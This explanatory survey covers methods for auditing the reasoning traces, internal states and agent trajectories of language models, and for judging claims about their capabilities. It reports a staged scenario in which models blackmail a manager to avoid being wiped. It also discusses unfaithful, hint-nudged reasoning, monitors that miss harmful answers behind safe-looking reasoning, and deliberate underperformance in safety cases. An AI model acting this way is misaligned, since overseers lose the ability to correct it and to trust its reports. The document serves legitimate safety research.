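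Macar and colleagues address this with a measure called resilience. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they repeat this until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds it survives is its resilience. They then calculate a stricter importance, using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

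$$\mathrm{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\, T_j \not\approx S_i) \;\|\; p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Macar and colleagues tested this on a staged scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that a manager will wipe it at five o'clock and that the manager is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally infer that a wish to survive causes the blackmail. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence.

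Sentences about self-preservation disappeared most easily, after about one to four rounds of resampling, and scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter importance measure. With two equally likely outcomes, a score of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points in probability. Planning sentences scored higher. The ordinary importance measure had given all types of sentence similar scores, so the extra rounds changed the result.

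The low score for self-preservation is more informative than the high score for planning. A continuation that never again mentions a plan to blackmail someone will rarely end in blackmail, so planning sentences would score highly almost by definition. Nothing similar explains the low score for self-preservation. But Macar and colleagues present that score as a null result about text, since a model could represent a goal internally that its stated reasons don't reflect.

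### Edits the model would not write

Researchers often test written reasoning by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from a different trace by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

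Off-policy insertions changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. On-policy insertions had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Judging only from the text around each insertion, the model continued as if the sentence were absent for 11 per cent of on-policy sentences and 24 to 28 per cent of off-policy ones.

Since the model's later passes depend only on the text, a sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it, but a handwritten sentence may fit the surrounding reasoning less well than one the model generated. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", came after a remark that only the manager could start the wipe. The model went on to quote the email that said so. A researcher who tried only such sentences could wrongly conclude that doubt has no influence on the model's decisions, or that none of its written reasoning does.

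The pattern was partly reversed on mathematics problems, where the model ignored 32 per cent of on-policy insertions but only 9 per cent of handwritten ones. This may be because a correction to a calculation depends less on context. The case for on-policy edits is therefore strongest for decisions like those in the blackmail scenario.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A chain of thought is unfaithful when it leaves out something that influenced the answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question. The model sometimes switches to B and gives reasons that never mention the professor.

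Macar and colleagues found 40 questions on which a wrong hint made the model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they chose one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that trace, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

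The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence responsible. The model also treated the biased text as its own reasoning after the hint was removed. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. At each step, the hint slightly changes which fact the model recalls or whether it rechecks something, and these changes add up. The word "Wait", which often marks a check, appeared 30 per cent less often with a hint.

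This differs from the usual account, in which the model settles on an answer first and then invents reasons for it. If reasoning is nudged, its steps still affect the answer, and a monitor looking for a false statement may not find one.

A later experiment seems to support the usual account. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked a small model to judge who was in the wrong in personal anecdotes. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. With a hint, only 15 per cent did, because the hinted answer was nearly certain from the start. But Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt while resampling, so it could influence every continuation directly, whereas Macar and colleagues removed it so that only the reasoning text could carry its influence. Macar and colleagues also used weaker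 hints than Du and colleagues, whose hint raised agreement with the suggested answer from 37 to 95 per cent. Both accounts may be right, depending on how strongly a hint determines the answer.

### Cheaper attribution within one trace

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A solution with 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence. If each continuation is on average half as long as a 4,208-token solution, that comes to about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. *Forking Fast* (2026) presents a statistical model meant to reduce the number of samples needed. It assumes that the likely outcome stays nearly constant for long stretches and then changes suddenly. The statistical model also helps distinguish real forks from sampling noise.

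AttriCoT, a method from IBM Research, avoids generating new text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take one finished trace, delete one sentence at a time and run the model over what remains. They record how the deletion changes the log probability of each later sentence and fit a linear model:

$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau)$$

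The $x_s$ are the sentences of the question, and the $y_\tau$ are the sentences of the model's output. $I$ is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if the researchers deleted it. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. One pass over the text gives the probabilities of all its tokens, so a trace of 144 sentences with a six-sentence question needs about 150 passes.

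To test the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the later text became. On school arithmetic, AttriCoT did 3 to 19 per cent better than the stronger version of attention suppression from *Thought Anchors*. On logic puzzles the two were almost equal. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, whose scores come from the same kind of deletion.

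AttriCoT can explain why the model wrote a given text, but it doesn't show what the model would have written otherwise. In the counting example, it could show that sentence 5 relies on sentence 4, but not that the model would probably have answered 70 without sentence 3. The second fact is usually the important one for judging what a model can do. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) has the same limitation because it blocks attention at selected points of a single trace and never generates a new continuation.

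### Patterns across many traces

Researchers can also spread their samples over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that decided whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. They generated 500 traces for each combination of a résumé and an applicant's name, but only one continuation from each sentence. One continuation gives almost no information about that sentence's effect, so they grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the effects within each cluster.

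A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of "yes" answers by up to 7.5 percentage points. Noting that an applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points for one résumé. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points for another, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about a point for four others. Nearly the same thought can raise the rate in one case and lower it in another, which is a reason not to generalise from a single trace.

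The names suggested different genders and ethnicities, but the traces almost never mentioned either. On average, differences in which clusters appeared in the traces accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names. The mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result fits the idea that unmentioned information affects decisions by changing what the model writes.

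Clustering can also show which strategies a model uses. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) build their categories of strategy from the traces, because a list written in advance would miss strategies nobody had thought of. An auditor who has seen a model solve a problem only by trial and error could learn from the clusters that it sometimes finds a direct proof.

Repeated attempts at the same problem can also expose misleading probes. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published type of probe that uses activations at the fourth token to predict whether a solution will succeed. The probe scored 0.849 across different problems, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, because its predictions reflected how hard the problem was rather than whether a particular attempt would fail.

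### Interpreting the scores

All the measures that compare meanings depend on a similarity threshold. A looser threshold finds more matches, so ideas seem more resilient and fewer replacements count as different. Sentence vectors are also crude, and may well place "it has 19 bits" very close to "it has 20 bits". When nearly every replacement repeats the original, the score is calculated from only a few samples, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

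Du and colleagues point out that KL divergence also doesn't distinguish a step towards the right answer from a step away from it, and that it rises even when probability only moves between two wrong answers. They instead use the change in the probability of reaching a particular answer, as in the table above. By this measure, only about 2 per cent of the steps written by a small model with its reasoning mode off clearly mattered, and even fewer did with it on.

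The wording of a step only partly indicates whether it matters. In one solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup changed nothing, while a similar sentence about the coordinates of a point raised the chance of the model's final answer from 52 to 94 per cent. Capable language models identified the important steps from the text better than chance, but fell far short of the accuracy that the noise in the data would allow. Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task did reasonably well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but poorly on correct ones. Some of what a model writes may hardly matter. When models played a game in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), deleting passages about moves far ahead barely affected their next move. An auditor who read those passages would overestimate how far ahead the models effectively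 plan, although this evidence comes from deletions, which are off-policy edits.

A limit on the length of continuations can create false turning points. If a solution needs 3,000 more tokens and the researcher allows 1,000, continuations can succeed only when they start near the end, whatever the sentences there contain. Bulut checked for this by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 pairings of a problem with a small model had a partial solution with a large advantage that a longer fresh attempt couldn't match. Continuing beat restarting in all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, so partial solutions had some value, but they mostly saved tokens and rarely made an otherwise unreachable answer possible.

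To resample an agent's run, an auditor has to restore the agent's files and programs as well as the text. If the agent has deleted a file or sent an email by its fortieth step, each continuation from that step must start from a fresh copy of the files and programs as they were then. This is easy in a sealed test environment but may be impossible on the live web.

A low score also doesn't mean that a step is unnecessary. Du and colleagues found that success was likely from the first step onwards in 24 per cent of a small model's traces with its reasoning mode off, and in 61 per cent with it on. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But a model that reliably tracks the order of five cups by writing down each new order would also have a success rate near 100 per cent from the first step. No sentence would raise that rate, even though the first pass would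 not contain the final order. Resampling shows where the outcome was in doubt, but an auditor has to erase the written steps to find out whether the model needs them.

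## How internal states are followed along reasoning and tool use

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the outcome of a solution, but not what the model computed while writing it. To find that out, researchers have to read activations at many points in a trajectory and relate the readings to one another. Most current methods take the same reading at every step and look for patterns, while a few try to trace influence from one step to the next.

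### An attribution graph for every step

An attribution graph explains one token, but researchers can build one for each step of a chain of thought. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the graphs look different when the model makes a mistake.

Circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV) first replaces each MLP with a sparse substitute called a transcoder. For each step of a solution, it builds a graph by tracing influence back from the model's output, and keeps the parts that account for about 80 per cent of that influence. It then reduces the graph to a fixed list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they activate, which layers they are in and how densely they connect. A standard classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

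The table compares the methods by the area under the ROC curve. The last column gives the share of correct steps that CRV wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the errors.

| Task | CRV | Best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its activations. Probes on the average activation of each step scored only 0.53 to 0.56, so the graphs contained information that these probes missed. But CRV would raise too many false alarms for most purposes, because only 0.2 per cent of the steps in the logic problems were wrong. To catch 19 of the 20 errors in 10,000 steps, an auditor would also have to check about 7,900 correct steps.

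The signs of an error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on logic scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together brought the score back to 0.71. An auditor would therefore need examples of the model's mistakes on the same kind of task, which means running the model on that task first.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct mistakes. When asked to compute 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 instead of first adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and let the model continue from there, it did the addition first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature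 that was too weak. These two cases show that a feature in the graph can cause a mistake, but not how often such repairs would work.

CRV checks each step separately and takes the text before it as given. If the model correctly adds a number it got wrong three steps earlier, the graph of the addition may look normal. Zhao and colleagues chose a model that doesn't search or backtrack, because long reasoning can obscure the computation in a single step. They also consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking.

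However, a single attribution graph could not represent a whole solution. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) compared attributions at different positions in text from Qwen3-4B and found that their patterns were similar for neighbouring tokens but changed substantially over longer stretches.

### Tracing influence from sentence to sentence

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) present CAGE, a framework that connects reasoning steps to one another but leaves out what happens inside each step. The nodes of its graph are sentences in the prompt and the model's output, not features.

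They first measure how strongly each sentence directly influences each later one, for example by blanking it out and recording how much less likely the later sentence becomes. Let $T_{ij}$ be the direct influence of sentence j on sentence i. CAGE sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

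It then adds up the influence along every path through the graph:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here A contains the direct influences, A² the influences that pass through one intermediate sentence, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. The sum has finitely many terms because a sentence can influence only later sentences.

Suppose a prompt says that a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and that it sells 30 pens. The model writes "The shop has 96 pens" and then "It has 66 left". With invented numbers, suppose the final sentence gets 0.1 of its influence directly from the sentence about boxes, 0.3 from the one about sales and 0.6 from "The shop has 96 pens". That intermediate sentence in turn gets 0.95 of its influence from the boxes and 0.05 from the sales. The total influence of the boxes on the final answer is

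$$0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.67$$

and that of the sales is 0.33. Someone who counted only direct influence would have concluded that the sales mattered three times as much as the boxes.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five measures of direct influence. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and checked whether each relevant sentence got a fair share of the influence. CAGE did better than counting direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40 per cent. In another test, they deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores. In every comparison, the probability of the original output fell faster when they followed CAGE's ranking.

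The simplifications that make CAGE's calculation possible also limit what it can explain. If an agent issues a dangerous command despite a warning in the prompt, CAGE would set the warning's influence to zero because the warning made the command less likely. An auditor would probably want to know that the model had overridden it. CAGE also assumes that influences combine linearly. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not as an interpretation of the model's internal computation.

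*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which measures attribution for whole spans of output and follows it back through the generated tokens for a limited number of steps.

### Probes at every token

A probe takes little enough compute to run at every token, so it can produce a curve of readings instead of a single one. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used such curves to predict whether seven open reasoning models would give a harmful answer. In 3 to 12 per cent of samples, depending on the model and dataset, the chain of thought seemed safe but the answer was harmful. A monitor that checks only the chain of thought could easily miss these cases.

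Readings at single tokens were too erratic to be useful. The predicted probability of harm moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The researchers therefore had the probe turn each activation into a list of values $z_i$ and keep the highest value so far for each entry in the list:

$$m_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

The prediction at token t depends on $m_t$, which summarises all the tokens up to t. On one test set, predictions from only the last token had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.72, and combining all tokens raised it to 0.925. An auditor who probed only the last token could wrongly conclude that the model's activations contain little information about the upcoming answer.

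They then trained a second classifier on the shape of the curve, including its trend, peaks and fluctuations. This helped most where the original probe worked badly. In 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the probe scored below 0.70, and using the shape raised the area by an average of 0.217. Some of these gains may be less impressive than they look. For example, one probe scored 0.31 on a new dataset, and reversing its predictions alone would have given 0.69.

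The curves didn't solve the problem of misleading reasoning either. When harmful answers followed safe-looking reasoning, the original probe and the shape classifier each caught about 40 per cent of them at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, with no significant advantage for the shape classifier.

Predicting mathematical errors was harder, with probes scoring between 0.66 and 0.76 on the MATH benchmark. For five of the seven models, classifiers trained on curves from GSM8K did not improve predictions on MATH, nor did those trained on MATH improve predictions on GSM8K. The classifiers also did nearly as well with the first 5 per cent of the chain of thought as with all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that faulty reasoning is unstable from the start. But few models will have made their decisive mistake so early, so the classifiers may be detecting hard problems instead,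 as Bulut found for a similar probe.

### Following one concept through the reasoning

Concept Walk also produces a curve, but from a fixed direction instead of a trained classifier. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, used it to study how Qwen3-4B considers safety when someone asks a music assistant for a playlist. They calculated the average activation for unsafe requests, such as a playlist celebrating fascism, and subtracted the average for similar but safe ones. The result is a direction v. For each reasoning step s, they averaged the activations of its tokens to get $h_s$ and measured how closely it points in the same direction:

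$$\alpha_s = \cos(h_s, v)$$

Plotting $\alpha_s$ for every step shows when the safety concept becomes more or less active, even if the text never mentions safety.

Li and colleagues inserted a flawed sentence halfway through the reasoning and let the model continue. They called a case "hard" if this changed the model's decision and "easy" if it didn't. The insertion shifted the curve for many steps in hard cases, such as a request for classic rock tunes, but only briefly in easy ones, such as a playlist for a bar crawl. They conclude that the model used its written reasoning in the hard cases and largely ignored it in the easy ones.

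This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers sorted the cases by whether the decision changed. A model that has changed its decision writes different sentences, which produce different activations, so the persistent shift may add little to what a reader could learn from the text. A stronger test would predict from the first step or two after the insertion whether the decision will change. There were also few unsafe requests. The researchers calculated the direction with the model's reasoning mode off, so the direction may not represent safety as well when the model reasons.

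### Gradients through sampled text

None of these methods identifies which parts of the network affect an outcome through all the text the model writes. Researchers call the search for such parts circuit discovery. The usual algorithms for it need gradients, which can't pass through a sampled token. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the standard solution is the policy gradient, and that could in principle work here too.

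Give each component of the network, such as an SAE feature or an attention head, a switch $z_j$. At 1, the component works normally. At 0, it takes the value it would have had with an altered prompt, and settings in between mix the two. Let $H_z$ be the network with these settings, and let F(x) be the score of a finished text x, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The score-function formula is

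$$\nabla_z \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim H_z}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim H_z}\left[F(x) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z \log H_z(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

The left-hand side is how the average score changes when someone moves the switches slightly. To estimate it, one generates many complete texts. For each text, one calculates how a small movement of the switches would change the log probability of the tokens it contains, multiplies this by the score, and then averages over all the texts. The tokens stay fixed during the calculation, so no gradient has to pass through the sampling. (If the score also depends directly on the switches, the formula needs another term.)

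Suppose a model writes a check in 30 per cent of its solutions. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a check and 40 per cent without one. Turning up a particular feature makes checks more common, at a rate of 0.2 per unit. The sum in the formula is then 0.2/0.3 for solutions with a check and −0.2/0.7 for those without, so the estimate is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times \frac{0.2}{0.3} - 0.7 \times 0.4 \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} = 0.18 - 0.08 = 0.10$$

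This is correct, since checks become more common at a rate of 0.2 and each check raises the chance of success by 0.5. The formula counts the feature's effect on the answer even though that effect occurs only through the text.

A proposal on an online forum is to calculate this gradient at several settings between 0 and 1 and add up the results, a technique called integrated gradients. This would score each component's effect across whole chains of thought. The switches could apply to the entire text or only to chosen steps. The author had not implemented the method, and noted that common software for running models makes it awkward to mix normal and altered activations during generation.

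One commenter doubted that the method would work on long chains of thought, because a tiny early change could lead to a completely different text. The author replied that if the system were truly chaotic, no method could estimate the average outcome well. But the average might respond smoothly to a feature even if the estimated gradient was very noisy, and then it might be better to generate many texts with and without the feature and compare them.

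The reply seems too pessimistic about chaotic systems, since resampling can measure a success rate without predicting any single solution. Noise is the more practical problem, because every token adds a random term to the sum. If these terms are of similar size, the noise grows with the square root of the length, so a solution of 4,208 tokens would have about 65 times the noise of a single token. Comparing texts with and without a feature avoids this sum but requires a new batch of texts for every feature, whereas the gradient scores all features at once.

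*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) comes closest to an implementation. Its method, Integrated Policy Gradient, combines policy gradients with integrated gradients to find components that influence a model's reasoning, and then adjusts their strength. On a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, adjusting components chosen with the plain policy gradient improved accuracy only modestly. Integrated Policy Gradient improved it more, including on the difficult AIME 2024 problems. This suggests that the gradients are precise enough to find some useful components in a small model, but it doesn't settle the objection about the much longer chains of thought that current reasoning models write.

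### Readings before each action

In an agent, the natural points to measure internal states are where the model decides what to do next. Tatsat and Shater averaged activations over the last 32 tokens before each action and turned them into SAE features at several layers. One probe used these features to predict whether the step required a tool. Another predicted whether the next tool call was low risk (such as looking something up), medium risk, or high risk (such as logging in or sending a message).

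In one financial conversation, the predicted need for a tool was 0.88 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and 0.20 on a follow-up turn that needed no new data. Across all test steps, the tool-need probe was right 75 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The risk probe was right 90 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS, but 89 per cent of the calls were low risk, so always answering "low" would have been right almost as often. The probe did identify 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

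The most useful result is that, in replays of recorded tasks, the tool-need probe flagged about three quarters of the tool calls that GPT-OSS should have made but didn't. The model missed 34 per cent of the calls it needed to make. The activations therefore often contained evidence that a step required a tool, even though the model didn't act on it.

Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on these test steps, but Tatsat and Shater prefer SAE features because an auditor can inspect them. However, labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language" explain little about why an agent needs a tool. In a test on ten steps, removing the ten most important features reversed four of the probe's predictions for GPT-OSS. This shows which features the probe relies on, but not what makes the model call a tool, because the researchers never changed the model's activations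 while it was running. They also left memory and planning out of the study, so the probes can flag successive decisions but don't show how an earlier one led to a later one.

### What controls the decision to call a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations. They found that a single verb in a programming request could determine whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. The model often called a tool when asked to "write" a function, but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They built 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb and produced different decisions. Qwen3-8B starts every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its response shows whether it is calling a tool.

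The tool-call vector is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt at layer 24, at the last position before the answer. Adding it to the activation made the model call a tool on every test prompt where it would otherwise have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped every call. The same vector, with its length adjusted, also controlled calls to search the web, query a database and send emails.

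The vector also affected tool use in the middle of long customer-service tasks, with up to 43 tools and more than 5,000 tokens of context. Adding it led to a tool call at 70 per cent of the points where the model would have answered in text. Subtracting it prevented only 37 per cent of calls, a much smaller share than on the short prompts. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the tool-call vector clearly influences tool use in real trajectories, but other factors must influence it too.

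The model's tendency to call tools comes mostly from the scaffold's prompt. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests. Without the part describing the tool-call format, it fell below one in a million. Requests to discuss something activate features that suppress the tendency, while requests to write something have little effect on it. Switching off five of these suppressing features, out of about 655,000, made the model call a tool on 25.5 per cent of the discussion prompts. An auditor who examined the model without its usual scaffold could therefore find almost no sign that it uses tools.

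The same pattern appeared in seven models from three families, though the vector worked less well in Granite 3.3 8B. Gong and colleagues studied only whether the model calls a tool, not whether it chooses the right one, fills in the details correctly or finishes the task. In the long tasks, they changed one decision at a time and looked at the next token, so the experiments don't show how an extra or missing call affects the rest of a trajectory.

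### An agent that invents parts of a web page

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these tools to one real failure. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of possible actions on a live web page. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed. It should have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

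A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would invent an action that was not on the list, with an ROC area of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Adjusting activations along a probe's direction while the model was writing the action corrected up to 85 per cent of the invented actions and made 7 per cent of the valid ones invalid. The researchers counted any action on the list as valid, so a corrected action could still be useless for the task.

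The direction also depended on how the scaffold presented the list. Changing the list from JSON format to plain numbered lines made the probe much less accurate and the adjustment much less effective. The probe had apparently learned something about the format as well as the failure.

Efforts to find the cause were less successful. Strengthening or weakening the best combination of attention heads and MLPs fixed only 8.9 per cent of the inventions. An SAE trained on ordinary text had no features that clearly related to the behaviour. The source of a valid action also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before. Scrambling the list had little effect in those steps, because the model could copy the element from its history.

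Comparing successful and failed runs was also difficult. Testing a component usually requires two prompts that differ in only one respect, but two steps of an agent's work may involve different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs by removing the valid action that the agent had chosen. The agent then invented an action only 38 per cent of the time, and the two runs could no longer be compared after a single step. The study's methods can therefore be used to predict and often prevent a bad action, but not to explain how earlier steps led the agent to choose it.

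### What a complete record would contain

Some causes of an agent's behaviour lie outside the model it runs on. Suppose a billing program returns a refund amount of 9000, in pence (£90). A different model, which summarises old work, records the refund in the agent's notes as £9,000. The agent later reads the note and sends the customer £9,000.

An attribution graph of Thursday's payment would probably trace the amount to the note and end there. The agent's model copied the number correctly, but the mistake had happened three days earlier in another model, partly because a program returned a number without a unit. An auditor would need a record of the whole system to explain the payment.

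| Part of the system | What to record | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Each model call | Model version, exact input, settings and every token produced | The agent read "9,000 pounds" and copied it |
| Scaffold | Its code, and everything it shortened, left out or discarded | It replaced the program's result with a summary |
| Tools | Program version, full call and result, and the files and data before and after | The program returned 9000 without a unit |
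| Stored notes | Which call wrote each note and which calls read it | The note dates from Monday |
| Other models | The same details as for the agent's own model | The summarising model misread the unit |
| People and outside sources | Messages, approvals, and web pages as they were at the time | Nobody checked the amount |

The record doesn't have to include activations if the auditor can recompute them by running the model again with the same weights and exact text. For a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, storing one 16-bit activation vector per layer takes about a megabyte per token. Three million tokens would take about three terabytes, whereas the tokens themselves fit into about 12 megabytes. But if another company runs one of the models, the auditor may have only its text and be unable to recover the activations.

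A log records what happened but doesn't establish what caused it. To test for a cause, the auditor has to change one thing at an earlier point and resample the run from there. If correcting the note to "90 pounds" nearly always leads to the right refund, the note was a cause of the error. If the agent had also repeated the wrong amount in an earlier message, correcting only the note might change nothing, just as scrambling the list of actions often made no difference to the web agent. The auditor would have to correct both copies to see their effect.

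Aghzal and colleagues point out that there are still few methods for tracing a failure across several steps and changes in an agent's environment. There is also no benchmark for testing such methods. A benchmark would need failures with known causes, and researchers could create some by planting faults like the wrong note in otherwise successful runs. They could then check whether a method traces each failure back to the planted fault.

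## How internal audits and elicitation are combined in capability claims

The methods for following a trajectory explain past runs. A claim about capability also covers future runs, including attempts by people with better tools, larger budgets or more patience than the evaluator. Developers and regulators often want a negative claim, such as "this model can't carry out a cyberattack on its own", but neither tests nor internal audits easily support one.

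### What a success, a failure and a missing feature prove

An agent that finds a real flaw in a program has shown that it can do so under the test conditions, even if it fails in later attempts. But any claim about that capability has to state the conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that without an account of the elicitation, a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration.

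The success also depends on the whole system. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, and the pipeline found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the pipeline's hand-made components, the same model pointed to the right line of code for two flaws and could not confirm any of them by triggering a crash.

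Failures are harder to interpret. If an agent's true success rate in some setup is p, it will fail n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, we can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. This upper bound applies only to the setup tested, and a better scaffold or further training could raise the rate. Even a low rate can be enough for someone who can keep trying. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds.

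A missing feature is weaker evidence of inability than a failed attempt, because the auditor may never have let the model try the task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains part of the problem with an argument about probes. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations for them must differ, but the activations may also differ when the readings are the same, because a probe can map different activations to one reading. The auditor can infer from matching readings that the activations are the same only if the probe preserves all the information in them, and a probe that outputs a single number discards nearly all of it.

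### What would turn an audit into an upper bound

Mahran also proves, in the other direction, that if a model can't tell two inputs apart and no answer is right for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. Suppose a model shrinks every photograph before processing it, and this makes photographs of a cracked pipe and a sound pipe identical. No prompt will help the model tell which pipe is cracked, though a tool that crops the original file could.

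Auditors rarely find anything as clear as two identical internal states. To get from "no feature for X was active" to "this system can't do X", they would need to establish four further premises. (The list is an inference from the ways audits fail, not a published standard.)

- Every way of doing X involves an internal state that the auditors know how to recognise.
- Their tool detects that state whenever it occurs.
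- They have run the model on the inputs where it would occur, including the late steps of long attempts.
- No tool, other model or later training can supply what is missing.

For an open-ended ability such as hacking, the first premise fails because nobody can list every way of doing it. The theorems about a single forward pass don't depend on the first two premises, since they hold whatever features the network has, but they don't cover a model that can write out intermediate steps.

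Arguments that a system is safe because it lacks some ability still depend mostly on tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions an argument based on understanding the system itself, but only as a theoretical possibility. Google DeepMind made a safety case, or structured argument, that its models were unable to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim was about the absence of dangerous internal capabilities. The reviewers also found no proof that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose.

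### Elicitation in practice

If evaluators can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, they can still raise the lower bound as far as possible. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes how the UK AI Security Institute standardised its elicitation work. Its examples of elicitation include groups of models that critique one another's outputs, as well as the usual prompts, tools and scaffolds.

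The protocol is a checklist. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and check that test questions haven't leaked into the material they use to improve performance. They find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says some of the advice on craft is still evolving.

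Evaluators can also match elicitation to a particular kind of attacker. Someone with little technical skill may only write prompts, while a well-funded group could build a multi-agent system and have experts check its output. An evaluator can test both setups and report a result for each, which is more informative than a single claim about what the model can do.

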